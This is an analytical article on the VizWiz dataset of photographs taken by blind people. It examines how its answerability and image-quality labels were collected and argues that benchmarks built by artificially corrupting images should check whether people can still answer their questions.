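# Answerability and Image-Quality Labels in VizWiz as a Model for Corrupted Visual Question Answering

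## Photographs by blind people and artificially corrupted images

VizWiz is a collection of photographs that blind people took with their phones, most with a spoken question about what was in the picture. Many of the photographs are blurred, dark or badly aimed, and the sighted people who later tried to answer the questions often replied that they could not answer from the picture. Researchers kept those replies as labels. The labels are relevant to separate research in which good photographs are deliberately damaged to test AI models, usually without checking whether a person could still answer from the damaged copy.

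Research on photographs by blind people and research on artificially corrupted images both concern visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a question about an image. Most current VQA systems are vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and produce text. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) notes that developers are building these models into driving systems, medical support tools and document processing, where noise, fog, compression artifacts and motion blur are routine. It therefore makes sense to test the models on bad images. The easy way to get them is to use a program to corrupt the images in a test set with known answers.

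Suppose a picture shows a milk carton with a sharp date stamp, the question is "When is the expiration date?", and the answer on file is 14 March. Testers blur the picture with a program, ask a model the same question about the blurred copy, and count only 14 March as correct. This is a fair test if a person can still read the date. If the blur has made the stamp illegible, a model that replies "12 March" gets no credit, and neither does a model that replies that the date is illegible, although a careful person would give the second reply. Testers can't learn from a wrong answer here how well the model copes with blur, because nobody could have done better. They learn hardly more from a right answer, since it may be a lucky guess.

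The question about the date is real. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) includes it as an example, under a photograph for which crowd workers agreed on the answer "unanswerable".

An inherited answer is one that testers carry over from the clean image to the damaged copy without checking. It is a surviving answer if people can still get it from the damaged copy, and a lost answer if they cannot. Whether an answer survives depends on the question as much as on the image. For example, blur that hides the date on the carton leaves its color visible. Brady, Morris and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Challenges in the Everyday Lives of Blind People*, make the same point about color questions. They add that background knowledge can also make a question answerable, as when a person infers Pepto-Bismol from a pink bottle on which only the letters "Pept" are visible.

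"Lost" here means that people can't read the information, though it may still be in the image file. When Gurari and colleagues prepared VizWiz for release, their privacy reviewers removed 578 questions with low-quality images because they suspected that image processing could reveal personal details that were not visible. A model might in principle recover information from pixels that no person can read. Human reading is still a sensible standard for a test of everyday usefulness, but a model that answers a lost question correctly has not necessarily guessed.

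### Corruptions and severity levels

A corruption is an artificial change that a program applies to a clean image, such as added blur or noise. Most corruptions have a severity level, usually a number from 1 to 5, that sets how strong the change is. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024) has 14 corruption functions and adds a level 0 for the untouched image. Each level corresponds to parameter values chosen to resemble realistic conditions, following the image-augmentation tool Imgaug and ImageNet-C, the 2019 benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich whose conventions much of the work on corruptions uses.

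Corruption suites have since grown. Saxena and colleagues apply 42 corruptions at low, middle and high severity, plus seven on-off changes such as flipping the picture or inverting its colors, for a total of 133 settings per model and dataset. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies 19 corruptions at five levels each to the images for 849 multiple-choice questions, producing 80,655 corrupted image-question pairs. Inspecting every copy by eye is understandably not standard practice, since having five annotators judge each pair would require more than 400,000 judgments.

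The usual score compares accuracy before and after. Write $I_i$ for the clean image, $Q_i$ for the question, $y_i$ for the recorded answer and $M$ for the model, and let $A(I_i, s)$ be the image after corruption $A$ at severity $s$. Leaving out the step that extracts the chosen option from the model's text, Saxena and colleagues compute

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[M(I_i, Q_i) = y_i], \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{A,s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[M(A(I_i, s), Q_i) = y_i],$$

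and report the difference between the two as the robustness drop. The image changes from the first formula to the second, but $y_i$ does not. That unchanged $y_i$ is the inherited answer. If a model falls from 80 correct answers in 100 to 60, the formula gives a drop of 20 points whether the 20 new failures are questions that any person could still answer or questions that nobody could.

The severity number does not settle which it is. It records how strongly a corruption was applied, and it is a poor guide even to how much the corruption affects a model. When Saxena and colleagues tested nine models on MMBench, a general multiple-choice benchmark, a low-severity "glass blur" lowered scores by 8.1 percentage points on average, while a high-severity change in brightness lowered them by 1.6. These results do not show that people would struggle with the first image and manage the second, because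 only models were tested. They do show that a tester cannot discard every image above, say, level 3 and assume that the rest are sound.

Correct answers need the same suspicion. As a control, Saxena and colleagues also ran every model with the image removed. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% on MMBench with clean images and dropped 48.2 points with no image, so it still answered about 42% of the questions correctly. On MMMU-Pro, a harder benchmark built around expert knowledge, the image added only 11.9 points on average across the nine models. Many correct answers on badly corrupted images could therefore come from the wording of the question and its options.

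### The VizWiz application

VizWiz began as an assistive tool rather than a test for AI. *VizWiz* (Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, October 2010) described an iPhone prototype that let users take a picture and speak a question. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, sent back answers, which the phone read aloud. Eleven blind people tried it for a week and asked 82 questions. The first answer to each question took a little over two minutes on average.

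Only 55 of the 82 questions (67.1%) could be answered from the photograph. Seventeen pictures were too blurry for the question and nine were too dark. Some pictures were borderline and produced several answers. One participant asked what temperature the oven was set to, and the replies were 425 degrees (with a remark that the image was hard to see), then 400, then 450. Anyone deciding whether a question can still be answered after an image is corrupted will meet similar cases, in which people give different answers.

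For a second version, the team added automatic checks that warned users about dark or blurred pictures before they sent them. Bigham and colleagues recognized that these checks have a limit, since a user may photograph a black sheet and ask what color it is. The picture would fail any test for darkness even though it contains the answer.

The free public application appeared in Apple's App Store on May 31, 2011. In its first year, according to Brady and colleagues, 5,329 people used it to ask 40,748 questions. They could send a question to paid workers or to their own friends by email, Facebook or Twitter. In the researchers' random sample of 1,000 questions, 41% asked what something was, 24% asked for a description (often of a color) and 17% asked for text to be read out. Most of the rest had no usable recording of a question. The researchers found that only 18% of the photographs had no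 blur, bad lighting, bad framing or obstruction.

The users could not see their pictures, so they could not catch a bad one before sending it. One user wanted to know how to cook a packaged meal. Workers replied quickly each time, but at first they could only say that the instructions were probably on the other side of the box and that the box was mostly out of the frame. The user needed several photographs and more than ten minutes to get the oven temperature. Practice seems to have helped only a little. The 25 most active users had asked an average of 283 questions each, and the quality of their pictures rose from 3.32 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant.

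This problem rarely shows up in ordinary image collections, because researchers usually gather them from the web, where somebody has already judged each picture worth posting. Gurari and colleagues observe that the questions in earlier VQA datasets were artificial. Crowd workers, research staff or templates produced them, and the dataset builders generally assumed that the image contained the answer. VizWiz questions come from blind people who needed an answer and could not tell whether their photo contained it.

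### From the application to the two label sets

Over four years, the application collected 72,205 questions from 11,045 users. Users agreed to let researchers share 48,169 of these questions anonymously. Gurari and colleagues had workers transcribe the recordings to keep users' voices out of the release, and removed material that could reveal someone's identity or private information, such as faces, bank statements, addressed mail and prescriptions. They also dropped 7,477 entries whose question had fewer than two words. The dataset they released in 2018 has 31,173 questions.

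The privacy review removed some blurred photographs and some showing the kind of thing people most need read to them, so the released photographs are a filtered sample of what blind users sent. The share of bad images in VizWiz may therefore differ from the rate in daily use.

The photographs have two sets of labels. VizWiz-VQA provides ten crowdsourced answers to each question, which also show whether the workers thought the question was unanswerable from its image, as they did for 28.6% of the questions. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (Chiu, Zhao and Gurari, 2020) introduced VizWiz-QualityIssues, in which five workers judged whether each of 39,181 images was recognizable and which flaws, such as blur or poor framing, it had. Of these images, 17% have no question because they came from users who only wanted a description.

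The size of the validation set differs between releases. The 2018 paper reports 20,000 questions for training, 3,173 for validation and 8,000 for testing, while lmms-eval's *Dataset Card for "VizWiz-VQA"*, which describes a copy for automatic model testing, lists 4,319 for validation and the same 8,000 for testing. A result on "the VizWiz validation set" may refer to either version. Work on the collection continues, and CVPR's *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, a half-day workshop at the 2026 computer vision conference, covers videos as well as photographs.

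### No clean copy, or no human check

VizWiz is realistic, but unlike every artificially corrupted benchmark, it has no clean copies of its flawed images. Chiu and colleagues note that this rules out quality measures that compare a damaged image with its original. It also limits what one can conclude from an unanswerable question. If a user asks for the date on a milk carton and the photograph is blurred, the blur may have made the date unreadable, or the date may have been on the back of the carton, where a sharp photograph would have missed it too. Nor can anyone run a model on a clean version of the photograph to see how the flaw affected its answer.

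Artificial corruption makes it easy to compare a model's output on clean and corrupted images. Sui and colleagues apply one corruption at a time and keep the question, answer options and correct answer fixed, so they can attribute any change in the output to that corruption. This is an advantage over VizWiz, which has no equivalent. But no person tries to answer the question from the corrupted image before the model is scored, so the procedure assumes that the correct answer stays the same. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) makes this assumption explicit for *Distract-Bench*, a benchmark of reasoning about images. It presents the benchmark's 20 corruptions as simulating natural changes "while preserving the underlying task semantics". One of the 20 removes the image completely, which preserves the answer only if the text was already enough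 to determine it.

The way Sui and colleagues choose their questions could make matters worse. They keep questions on which three small models change their answers as the corruption varies, and the resulting set leans toward web pages, maps and charts. These questions separate models well, but they depend on small text, which blur would probably make unreadable first. A model that can no longer read the text may well change its answer from one corruption level to the next, so the filter could keep questions that can't be answered from the corrupted image. We don't know how many it keeps without people checking them.

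Artificial damage may also differ from the real kind. Chiu and colleagues ran five existing programs for rating image quality on the VizWiz photographs, and the ratings of recognizable and unrecognizable images overlapped heavily. They suspect this is partly because artificial blur, noise and compression look different from the results of poor focus, light and aim. The evidence is suggestive at best, since they offer an equally good second explanation, that an ugly image can still be recognizable. The difference in aim is clearer, because a program starts from a properly framed photograph, and blurring it does not move the label out of view. Real flaws also occur together, as when a blurred picture is badly framed too, and Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their single corruptions do not cover such mixtures or the artifacts of actual cameras.

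A benchmark builder can still borrow the VizWiz labels, because the annotators' task does not depend on how the image was degraded. The annotators looked at an image and a question, then either answered or said they could not. People can do the same with a corrupted copy, and the builder also has the clean photograph, which shows what the answer was before the corruption.

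## How annotators decided that a question could not be answered

Gurari and colleagues collected new answers for every question in the 2018 release instead of reusing those that blind users had received through the application. They adapted the protocol of VQA 1.0, an earlier dataset. For each question, ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, all in the United States, looked at the photograph and typed a brief phrase as an answer. The researchers told them in the instructions that the photographers were blind.

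Gurari and colleagues added two replies to the older protocol. Workers were to type "Unsuitable Image" if the picture was "too poor in quality to answer the question", meaning all white, all black or too blurry. They were to type "Unanswerable" if the question could not be answered from the image, for instance because the two were unrelated. The first reply fits a blurred date on a milk carton, and the second fits a sharp photograph of the wrong side of the carton. Bad framing is harder to classify, because a worker could reasonably choose either reply for a sharp picture that cuts off half the date.

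The rest of the instructions encouraged workers to answer. Workers who did not know something, such as a dog's breed, were to give their best guess. If a question made no sense, they were to try anyway and mark themselves as unsure. After each reply they pressed "no", "maybe" or "yes" to show whether they thought they had answered correctly. A worker facing a smeared label therefore had instructions both to guess and to decline, with little guidance on when to stop guessing.

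### The competing rates

Gurari and colleagues counted a question as unanswerable if at least half of its ten replies were either "unsuitable image" or "unanswerable". They added the two together, so four "unsuitable image" replies and one "unanswerable" were enough. About 8,900 questions met this threshold. Other sources give other rates of unanswerable questions. *Vision and Text Transformer for Predicting Answerability on Visual Question Answering* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2021), which trained a model to predict answerability on the larger 2020 release, gives two.

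| Rate | What it counts | Questions covered |
|---|---|---|
| 28.63% | At least five of ten replies are one of the two special replies | 2018 release |
| 34.6% | Answer type is "unanswerable" | 2018 release |
| 27% | Labeled unanswerable (5,542 of 20,523) | 2020 release, training |
| 32% | Labeled unanswerable (1,382 of 4,319) | 2020 release, validation |

The first two rates come from the same paper, in which Gurari and colleagues sorted questions into the answer types "yes/no", "number", "unanswerable" and "other". They do not explain how they assigned the types, but most likely each question took the type of its most common reply, which can have far fewer than half the votes.

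The two rules disagree on a validation question in which a user asked, "How big do you think my TV is?" Two workers replied "unanswerable". The other eight gave sizes from 15 to 32 inches, but no two typed the same answer, because "32 inches" and "32 inch" count as different strings. "Unanswerable" is therefore the most common reply, with two votes out of ten, although the question is answerable under the half rule. Gurari and colleagues found that the most popular answer came from exactly two people for 9.67% of all questions. Because the most common reply often has so little support, the half rule is the better guide to what people could answer.

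The gap between 27% and 32% in the later release is harder to explain. It is more than six standard errors, too large to be chance if the questions were assigned to splits one by one at random. However, the questions are not independent. The first hundred validation questions include two about a book called *Dog Years* and two asking for an Office product key, presumably from users who tried again. If such runs of similar pictures stay together in one split, the rates can differ more by chance.

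The questions added after 2018 may also matter. The later release has 523 more questions for training and 1,146 more for validation. If the old questions stayed in their original splits, new ones make up over a quarter of the validation set and under 3% of the training set. In *VizWiz-Priv*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2019) worked with 13,626 shared pictures that the first release had left out because they had no question or because reviewers had flagged them as private. An added picture with a question therefore probably came from the flagged group. The team found private content in 5,537 of the pictures and replaced it with generated filler. Of these 5,537 pictures, 1,403 had questions, and 62% of the questions asked about the private content itself.

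If pictures edited in this way entered the validation set, some of its questions became unanswerable because the researchers edited the pictures, not because the photographer aimed or focused badly. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why the training rate is lower than the 28.63% for the whole 2018 release. Le and colleagues do not give the vote threshold behind their counts, so a change of rule could also have affected the rates. A rate quoted for "VizWiz" means little unless the release, the split and the rule are also given.

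### What became of "unsuitable image"

The current release merges the two special replies, "unsuitable image" and "unanswerable", into "unanswerable", as its answers make clear. In 2018, at least two workers had replied "unsuitable image" for 28% of the images. The phrase does not occur in the thousand replies to the first hundred questions of the current validation set. One of the questions, which asked what a fortune cookie said, has nine replies of "unanswerable" and one of "too blurry". Some of those nine workers probably typed "unsuitable image", but nobody can now tell how many.

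Merging the two replies doesn't affect the half rule, which already added them together, but it removes the reason for the refusal. Gurari and colleagues had presented the separate replies as a way to find out whether quality or content was to blame. Someone studying corrupted images needs that distinction, because a corruption such as blur can make an image too poor to answer from but can't change which side of a carton was photographed. A user who searches the merged labels for questions that poor quality made unanswerable will also collect sharp photographs of the wrong thing.

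There are two partial remedies. One is to use an archived copy of VizWiz version 1.0, which predates the merger. The other is to use a separate set of labels from *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari, 2019). For that paper, five workers saw each photograph and question along with the ten answers, and ticked every reason why the answers differed. The nine reasons on the list include a low-quality image, a good image that does not contain the answer, and an invalid question. A reason counted if at least two workers ticked it.

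Bhattacharya and colleagues wanted to explain why annotators disagreed, so they left out questions for which all ten answers were identical. Their labels therefore exclude any picture so bad that all ten workers typed "unsuitable image".

The workers also did not clearly separate the reasons. Bhattacharya and colleagues measured how strongly one reason goes with another on a scale where 0 means the first makes the second no more likely and 1 means the second is always present when the first is. In VizWiz, the score was 0.89 for an invalid question going with a missing answer and 0.44 for a low-quality image going with a missing answer. The researchers suggest that people call a question invalid when they can't find its answer in the picture. If so, even the original two replies probably separated quality from content less cleanly than their definitions suggest.

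### Two questions, vote by vote

In the first entry in the current validation set, the user said, "Ok. There is another picture I hope it is a better one", which is not really a question. Eight workers, well over the threshold, replied "unanswerable". One replied "cannot repair this computer automatically" and one replied "blank screen".

The main problem, though, is that the workers had no question to answer, presumably because the user had asked it with an earlier photograph. At least one worker could apparently read the picture, since the reply about the computer looks like an error message copied from a screen. In *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, Davis (2021) sorts unanswerable visual questions into 13 categories, separating "not a question" from "low-quality image", and notes that VizWiz has both. Davis recommends telling the user when there is a problem with the picture,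 but the sensible response to a remark like this one is to ask what the user means.

The eight workers in the majority were right in substance, but the two who described the screen followed the instructions more closely, since the instructions told everyone to attempt questions that made no sense. A benchmark builder who starts from clean images can avoid such cases by first checking that each question can be answered from the clean image.

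The second entry is a real question: "Can you tell me what this medicine is please?" Five workers replied "night time", one "night time medicine", one "night time cold medicine" and two "unanswerable". The last replied "no", which is most likely also a refusal, since the question begins "Can you tell me". Counting it as a refusal gives seven answers and three refusals, so the question is answerable under the half rule.

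"Night time" may not have answered the user's question. It is evidently wording from the package, not the name of a drug, and someone who wants to know whether the medicine is safe to take needs the brand or the ingredients. The workers who declined may have read the same two words and decided that they did not identify the medicine, or they may have been unable to read anything. The votes do not show which. On a corrupted copy of such a picture, large words like "night time" could stay legible after the small print had become unreadable, so a tester would have to decide beforehand whether the large words or the small print counted as the answer.

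### Refusals, guesses and the number of votes

Gurari and colleagues gave workers one box for both answers and refusals. The alternative is a separate yes-or-no item on whether the question can be answered. The single box has an advantage, because a worker who thinks a question is answerable has to show it by answering. With only the separate item, a worker could tick "yes" without trying to answer the question.

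The weakness is that people don't type refusals consistently. Replies in the validation set include "no idea", "image cutoff cant read" and "cannot read url image too far away". These are more informative than "unanswerable", but a program that counts only the special replies will miss them. When one user asked, "Can you see what's on the screen?", three workers replied "unanswerable", five replied "no", and two described a message about canceling something. Such a program would count three refusals, though an ordinary reader would count eight. A button for declining, next to the answer box, would have prevented this and kept the advantage of making people prove their answers.

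The single box also gives workers no way to show that they are unsure of an answer. The confidence buttons help with this, and version 1.0 includes a confidence value with every answer. The buttons are less useful for refusals. When asked whether they had answered correctly, a worker who typed "unanswerable" could press "no" because there was no answer, or "yes" because declining was correct.

Guessing is the more serious problem, since the instructions encouraged it. The eight sizes given for the television look like estimates, and the largest is more than twice the smallest. Bhattacharya and colleagues allow for this when they define a missing answer, noting that some of the answers then "reflect guesses". Each guess means one fewer vote for "unanswerable", so guessing lowers the measured rate of unanswerable questions. It could do more damage on a corrupted benchmark, where a guess may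 match the answer carried over from the original image. If a banknote is blurred beyond recognition, a worker who guesses among a handful of denominations will sometimes be right, and the question will seem to be still answerable. Workers who judge corrupted images should be instructed to decline to answer rather than guess.

Ten votes are more than most questions need, but they help with the borderline ones. When a user asked for the expiration date on a bus pass, six workers gave July 8, 2011, in four different spellings, three replied "unanswerable" and one replied "blurry". If only three of these ten workers, picked at random, had seen the picture, there would have been a one-in-three chance that at least two of them declined to answer, making the question count as unanswerable. With five workers, the chance would still have been 26%. For the remark about "another picture", three workers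 would have had a 93% chance of reaching the same verdict as all ten.

Requiring more agreement within a small group of annotators is not a good substitute for using a larger group. Bhattacharya and colleagues had five workers label why the answers to each VizWiz question differed. At least two workers agreed on a reason for nearly all of the 29,921 questions, but all five agreed on one for only 9,932.

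The half rule also wrongly treats a refusal and an answer as equal evidence. Asked "What is the tag number?", five workers replied "unanswerable", three replied "1545" and two gave the model number PP41L. Under the rule, five refusals make the question unanswerable. But three people would not guess the same four digits, so the picture was legible, and the workers probably disagreed about which number was the tag. VizWiz has no better photograph to check the answer against. A builder of a corrupted dataset who has the clean image can check whether 1545 is correct, and if it is, the three matching readings should outweigh the five refusals.

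## How annotators labeled unrecognizable images and quality flaws

To collect the VizWiz-QualityIssues labels, Chiu and colleagues showed each photograph to five workers without the user's question. Each worker had to describe what was in the photograph or say that they could not recognize it.

A worker could either write a one-sentence caption or press a button that filled the caption box with "Quality issues are too severe to recognize the visual content." The worker then ticked every flaw in the image from a list: blur, too bright, too dark, obstruction (such as a finger over the lens), framing (parts of necessary items missing from the picture), rotation, "other" and "none". Workers had to tick at least one box, and a label counted if at least two of the five workers chose it. They could zoom in, pan and rotate the image before deciding.

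### What "recognizable" meant

Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020) released the captions as a separate dataset, VizWiz-Captions, in *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*. They had told workers to write at least eight words, describe whatever might matter to a blind person, and summarize any text instead of copying it. "A carton of milk standing on a kitchen counter" would have been an acceptable caption even if the date on the carton was too blurred to read. The image would then count as recognizable, although nobody could have answered a question about the date.

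Captions often don't contain the answer to the question a user asked about an image. Gurari and colleagues took 24,842 answerable questions and searched each image's five captions for the most common answer. They found it word for word in at least one caption for 33% of the questions. Exact matching misses answers phrased differently, but when one of the researchers read the captions for a sample of 300 questions, they still found the answer for only 32%. The workers who wrote the captions may have seen more than they wrote down. They had no way of knowing what the user wanted, which bothered some of them.

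In *I Hope This Is Helpful*, Simons, Gurari and Fleischmann (2020) analyzed 1,064 comments that workers left on this task. Sixteen comments asked for more context, such as the purpose of the images. Others show that workers were unsure when to press the button for unrecognizable images. The instructions reserved it for images whose content was "impossible to recognize", such as an entirely black or white picture. One worker was reluctant to press it but could only guess that a picture showed a video game on a television, and did not know whether guessing was allowed.

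Several workers wanted more options, including one for things they personally could not recognize. Another 18 comments were about blank or missing images, most of which had failed to load. The task had no separate reply for these cases, so workers may have pressed the button because of a bad photograph, an unfamiliar object or a technical fault.

### How many votes make an image unrecognizable

Gurari and colleagues report the share of images by how many of the five workers pressed the button. Adding these shares from the bottom of the table up gives the rate of unrecognizable images at each vote threshold.

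| Workers who pressed the button | Share of images | Rate of unrecognizable images if at least this many must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.5% | – |
| 1 | 16.7% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 14.8% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 8.9% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 2.2% |

The 14.8% for two votes is exactly the rate that Chiu and colleagues report, so both papers almost certainly count the same replies.

An image counts as unrecognizable if at least two of five workers pressed the button, which is a low threshold. Exactly two workers did so for 5.9% of the images (about 2,300). These make up 40% of all the images counted as unrecognizable. A question counts as unanswerable only if at least five of ten replies mark it that way. Requiring at least half the votes for images too would mean three of five, and would lower the unrecognizable rate from 14.8% to 8.9%. The 14.8% rate for unrecognizable images and the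 28.63% rate for unanswerable questions are therefore based on different levels of agreement.

The votes are far from random, though. Workers pressed the button in about one reply in eight. If they had pressed it at random at that rate, all five would have pressed it for roughly one image in the collection, but they did so for about 860.

An "unrecognizable" vote deserves less trust when only one of the five workers cast it. A sixth of all images have exactly one such vote, and these lone votes make up about a quarter of all "unrecognizable" votes. They are this common even though Gurari and colleagues treated a lone vote as a reason to review a worker's captions, and blocked workers they considered problematic from later batches. If one vote were enough to label an image "unrecognizable", more than half of the images with that label would be ones the other four workers had not flagged.

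Captioning programs scored much lower on images with three or four votes, which suggests a threshold of three, but the scoring method would have caused some of that drop. Gurari and colleagues scored programs by, roughly, the share of their words that also occurred in the human captions. The highest-scoring program got 72.2 on images with no votes, 65.1 on images with one or two, and 35.6 on images with three or four. The researchers left the button's stock sentence out of the comparison, so an image with three or four votes had at most two human captions left to match.

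Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, in effect required three votes to exclude an image. They wanted product photographs that people could describe, and kept images for which at most two workers had pressed the button. Their final set includes 729 photographs in which the researchers saw no distortion and could identify the product. Five of these photographs had two button presses each, so they count as unrecognizable under the two-vote rule. Perhaps the pictures had not loaded for those workers.

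Five cases are too few to discredit the rule, but they show what kind of error it allows. The released labels include the number of votes, so users can set their own threshold. A low threshold is safer for users who need all the remaining images to be recognizable, and a high one is safer for those who need to be sure that the excluded images were unrecognizable.

### How common each flaw was

Chiu and colleagues also applied the two-vote rule to the flaws. They calculated how often unrecognizable images had each flaw, and how often images with each flaw were unrecognizable.

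| Label | Share of all images | Unrecognizable, among images with this label | With this label, among unrecognizable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 55.6% | 18.9% | 71.2% |
| Blur | 41.0% | 25.5% | 71.0% |
| Rotation | 17.5% | 8.3% | 9.9% |
| Too dark | 5.6% | 47.3% | 18.1% |
| Too bright | 5.3% | 40.5% | 14.6% |
| Obstruction | 3.6% | 47.5% | 11.6% |
| Other | 0.8% | 78.2% | 4.1% |
| None | 48.4% | 3.9% | 12.7% |

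The first column shows framing flaws in 55.6% of the images, which appears to contradict Chiu and colleagues' statement that 51.6% have quality flaws. The 51.6% is what remains after subtracting the 48.4% of images labeled "none", and this subtraction would give the correct share only if no image could have both "none" and a flaw.

An image gets a label when at least two of the five workers choose it, so it can be labeled both "none" and with a flaw. If two workers tick "none", two tick framing and the fifth ticks blur, the image counts as both free of flaws and badly framed. The shares for "none" and framing add up to 104%, so at least 4% of the images have both labels.

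The vote counts that Garg and colleagues tabulate fit this explanation. Each flaw has its own count from zero to five, as does "none", and nothing reconciles these counts. Even among the 729 photographs without visible distortion, 200 had one vote for framing and 109 had one vote for blur.

Workers probably cast stray votes for framing because they had to decide which items were "necessary" without knowing what the photographer wanted. A close-up that shows only the date on a milk carton is badly framed as a picture of the carton but excellent for answering a question about the date. Workers may label a photograph of the whole front of the carton "none" even though it doesn't show the date.

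Many images fall between clearly good and clearly bad. Garg and colleagues started from 14,398 images that contained text and that at least three workers had captioned. In 2,599 of them, four or five workers ticked "none" and no flaw had more than one vote. In 5,432, four or five workers agreed on a flaw. The other 6,367 images, or 44%, met neither condition. The two-vote rule labels these images too, and a user who sees only the final labels can't tell them from the clear cases.

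Two of Garg's colleagues inspected the product photographs and found that the two-vote rule identified blur and framing problems well but not rotation. They relabeled rotation themselves, counting a product as rotated if it was more than 45 degrees from its natural position. They judged that seventeen photographs with four or five votes for rotation were not rotated at all. So much agreement on an error suggests a technical cause. Phone photographs often carry an orientation tag that some software ignores, so the workers may have seen these pictures sideways.

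### Which flaws went with unrecognizable images

Obstruction and bad exposure carried the highest risk among the named flaws. Chiu and colleagues write that the risk is "just over 40%", but their chart shows 47.5% for obstruction, 47.3% for too dark and 40.5% for too bright. The risk for "other" was higher, at 78.2%, though that label applies to only about 300 images.

The paper's text gives no such rates for blur and framing, the two most common flaws. Bayes' rule supplies them from numbers that the text does give. Write $U$ for an unrecognizable image and $F$ for a flaw:

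$$P(U \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(F)}.$$

For blur this is $0.710 \times 0.148 / 0.410$, or 25.6%. For framing it is $0.712 \times 0.148 / 0.556$, or 19.0%. These match the chart's 25.5% and 18.9% apart from rounding.

Three quarters of the blurred photographs were therefore still recognizable. Blur does matter, since only about 7% of images without it were unrecognizable. The difference for framing is smaller, with 19% of poorly framed images unrecognizable compared with roughly 10% of the rest. Because blur is so common, far more unrecognizable images are blurred than dark, even though a dark photograph is nearly twice as likely to be unrecognizable as a blurred one.

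These rates should not be applied to artificial corruptions. Workers marked only whether a flaw was present, not its severity, so 25.5% is an average over everything from slight softness to a complete smear and doesn't correspond to any one severity level. Workers may also have been more willing to tick "too dark" when the darkness hid something, which would raise the rate for dark images without making darkness itself any more harmful.

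Rotated images were unrecognizable only 8.3% of the time, compared with 14.8% for all images. Chiu and colleagues point out that viewers can tilt their heads or turn the picture on the screen. This explains why rotation does little harm, but not why the rate is below average. A more likely reason for the low rate is that workers must recognize at least part of the content before they can tell which way is up, so they would not tick rotation for a completely dark picture.

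The 3.9% for "none" looks like another contradiction, because about 740 photographs were labeled both free of flaws and too poor to recognize. Chiu and colleagues take it as a sign that the task is subjective. It could equally come from the threshold, if two workers pressed the button and two others saw nothing wrong. Some of these photographs may also be sharp but show objects that a worker did not know.

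Even when workers could caption a flawed photograph, its details were often uncertain. Garg and colleagues began with 1,696 product photographs in which at least four workers had ticked a flaw and at least three had written a caption. The researchers tried to record the product, brand and variety, searching for pictures of the product online when they were unsure. They dropped photographs whose product they could not establish, which left 1,130. About a third of the photographs were good enough to caption but not to identify the product reliably, so recognizability is only a rough guide to whether a particular question has an answer.

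### Flaws that occurred together

To measure how flaws combine, Chiu and colleagues did not want to rely on how many images had both. Framing problems are so common that they will turn up alongside almost anything. They defined an interrelation index for two flaws $A$ and $B$:

$$I(A,B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)}{P(B)} - \frac{P(B \mid \text{not } A)}{P(B)}.$$

The index is the difference between how often $B$ occurs in images with $A$ and in images without it, divided by how often $B$ occurs overall. It is zero if the flaws are unrelated, positive if they tend to occur together and negative if they tend to occur apart. For blur ($A$) and bad framing ($B$), it is 0.28. Since 55.6% of all images were badly framed, this is a gap of about 16 percentage points, with about 65% of blurred images badly framed compared with 49% of the others.

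Chiu and colleagues also say that the index measures causality from $A$ to $B$. It does not. A little algebra turns it into

$$I(A,B) = \frac{1}{1-P(A)}\left(\frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)\,P(B)} - 1\right).$$

Swapping $A$ and $B$ changes only the factor in front of the parentheses, which depends only on how common the first flaw is. The index is higher from blur to darkness (0.42) than from darkness to blur (0.27) only because blur is more common, so the difference isn't evidence that blur causes darkness more than darkness causes blur. A dark room may well cause blur, since cameras need longer exposures in poor light, but the index can't show this.

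The formula is more useful for recovering how many images had two labels at once. For "none" and framing, the index is −0.71. Chiu and colleagues read the negative values for "none" as showing that it does not occur together with flaws, but a negative value means only that the two occur together less often than chance would predict. Solving for the overlap gives

$$0.484 \times 0.556 \times (1 - 0.71 \times 0.516) \approx 0.17.$$

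About 17% of all images were labeled both "none" (free of flaws) and badly framed, far more than the minimum of 4%. Adding them to the 51.6% without the label "none" brings the share of images with at least one flaw to about 69%. "Roughly half" is therefore an understatement if two votes are enough to establish a flaw, and a fair summary only if two votes for "none" overrule the votes for framing.

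The same calculation shows that about 27% of all images were both blurred and badly framed, a mixture that single corruptions leave out.

Chiu and colleagues say that almost all flaws tend to occur together. Of the 15 pairs among the six named flaws, the index is positive for ten, zero for one and negative for four. It is highest, at nearly 1.5, for obstruction and too much brightness. A finger over the lens that reflects the flash would produce both, though this is a guess.

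Annotators labeled 0.53% of images both "too dark" and "too bright," more than the roughly 0.3% expected by chance. Chiu and colleagues found that many of these images showed a bright spot in dark surroundings. The phone had turned on its flash automatically in a poorly lit place, and the photographer could not see that it had. A program that darkens or brightens a whole image evenly would not reproduce this pattern.

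The four negative pairs are rotation with darkness, rotation with brightness, rotation with obstruction, and darkness with framing. Annotators probably could not see which way up a dark picture was or what it had cut off, so they did not tick the rotation or framing boxes. It seems unlikely that blind photographers hold the phone straighter or aim it better in the dark. The labels record only the flaws that people noticed, and one flaw can hide another. If a benchmark builder darkens a badly framed photograph, annotators may stop reporting the framing even though it has not changed.

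## How often poor image quality removes the answer

Most VizWiz photographs have both an answerability label and a recognizability label. Chiu and colleagues put the two together and report four percentages:

- 28.7% of questions were unanswerable.
- 14.8% of images were unrecognizable.
- 58.7% of questions about unrecognizable images were unanswerable.
- 30.2% of unanswerable questions had an unrecognizable image.

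They do not give the vote threshold behind the 28.7%. Gurari and colleagues got 28.63% by requiring five refusals out of ten, so the 28.7% almost certainly comes from the same rule. An image needed only two votes out of five to count as unrecognizable.

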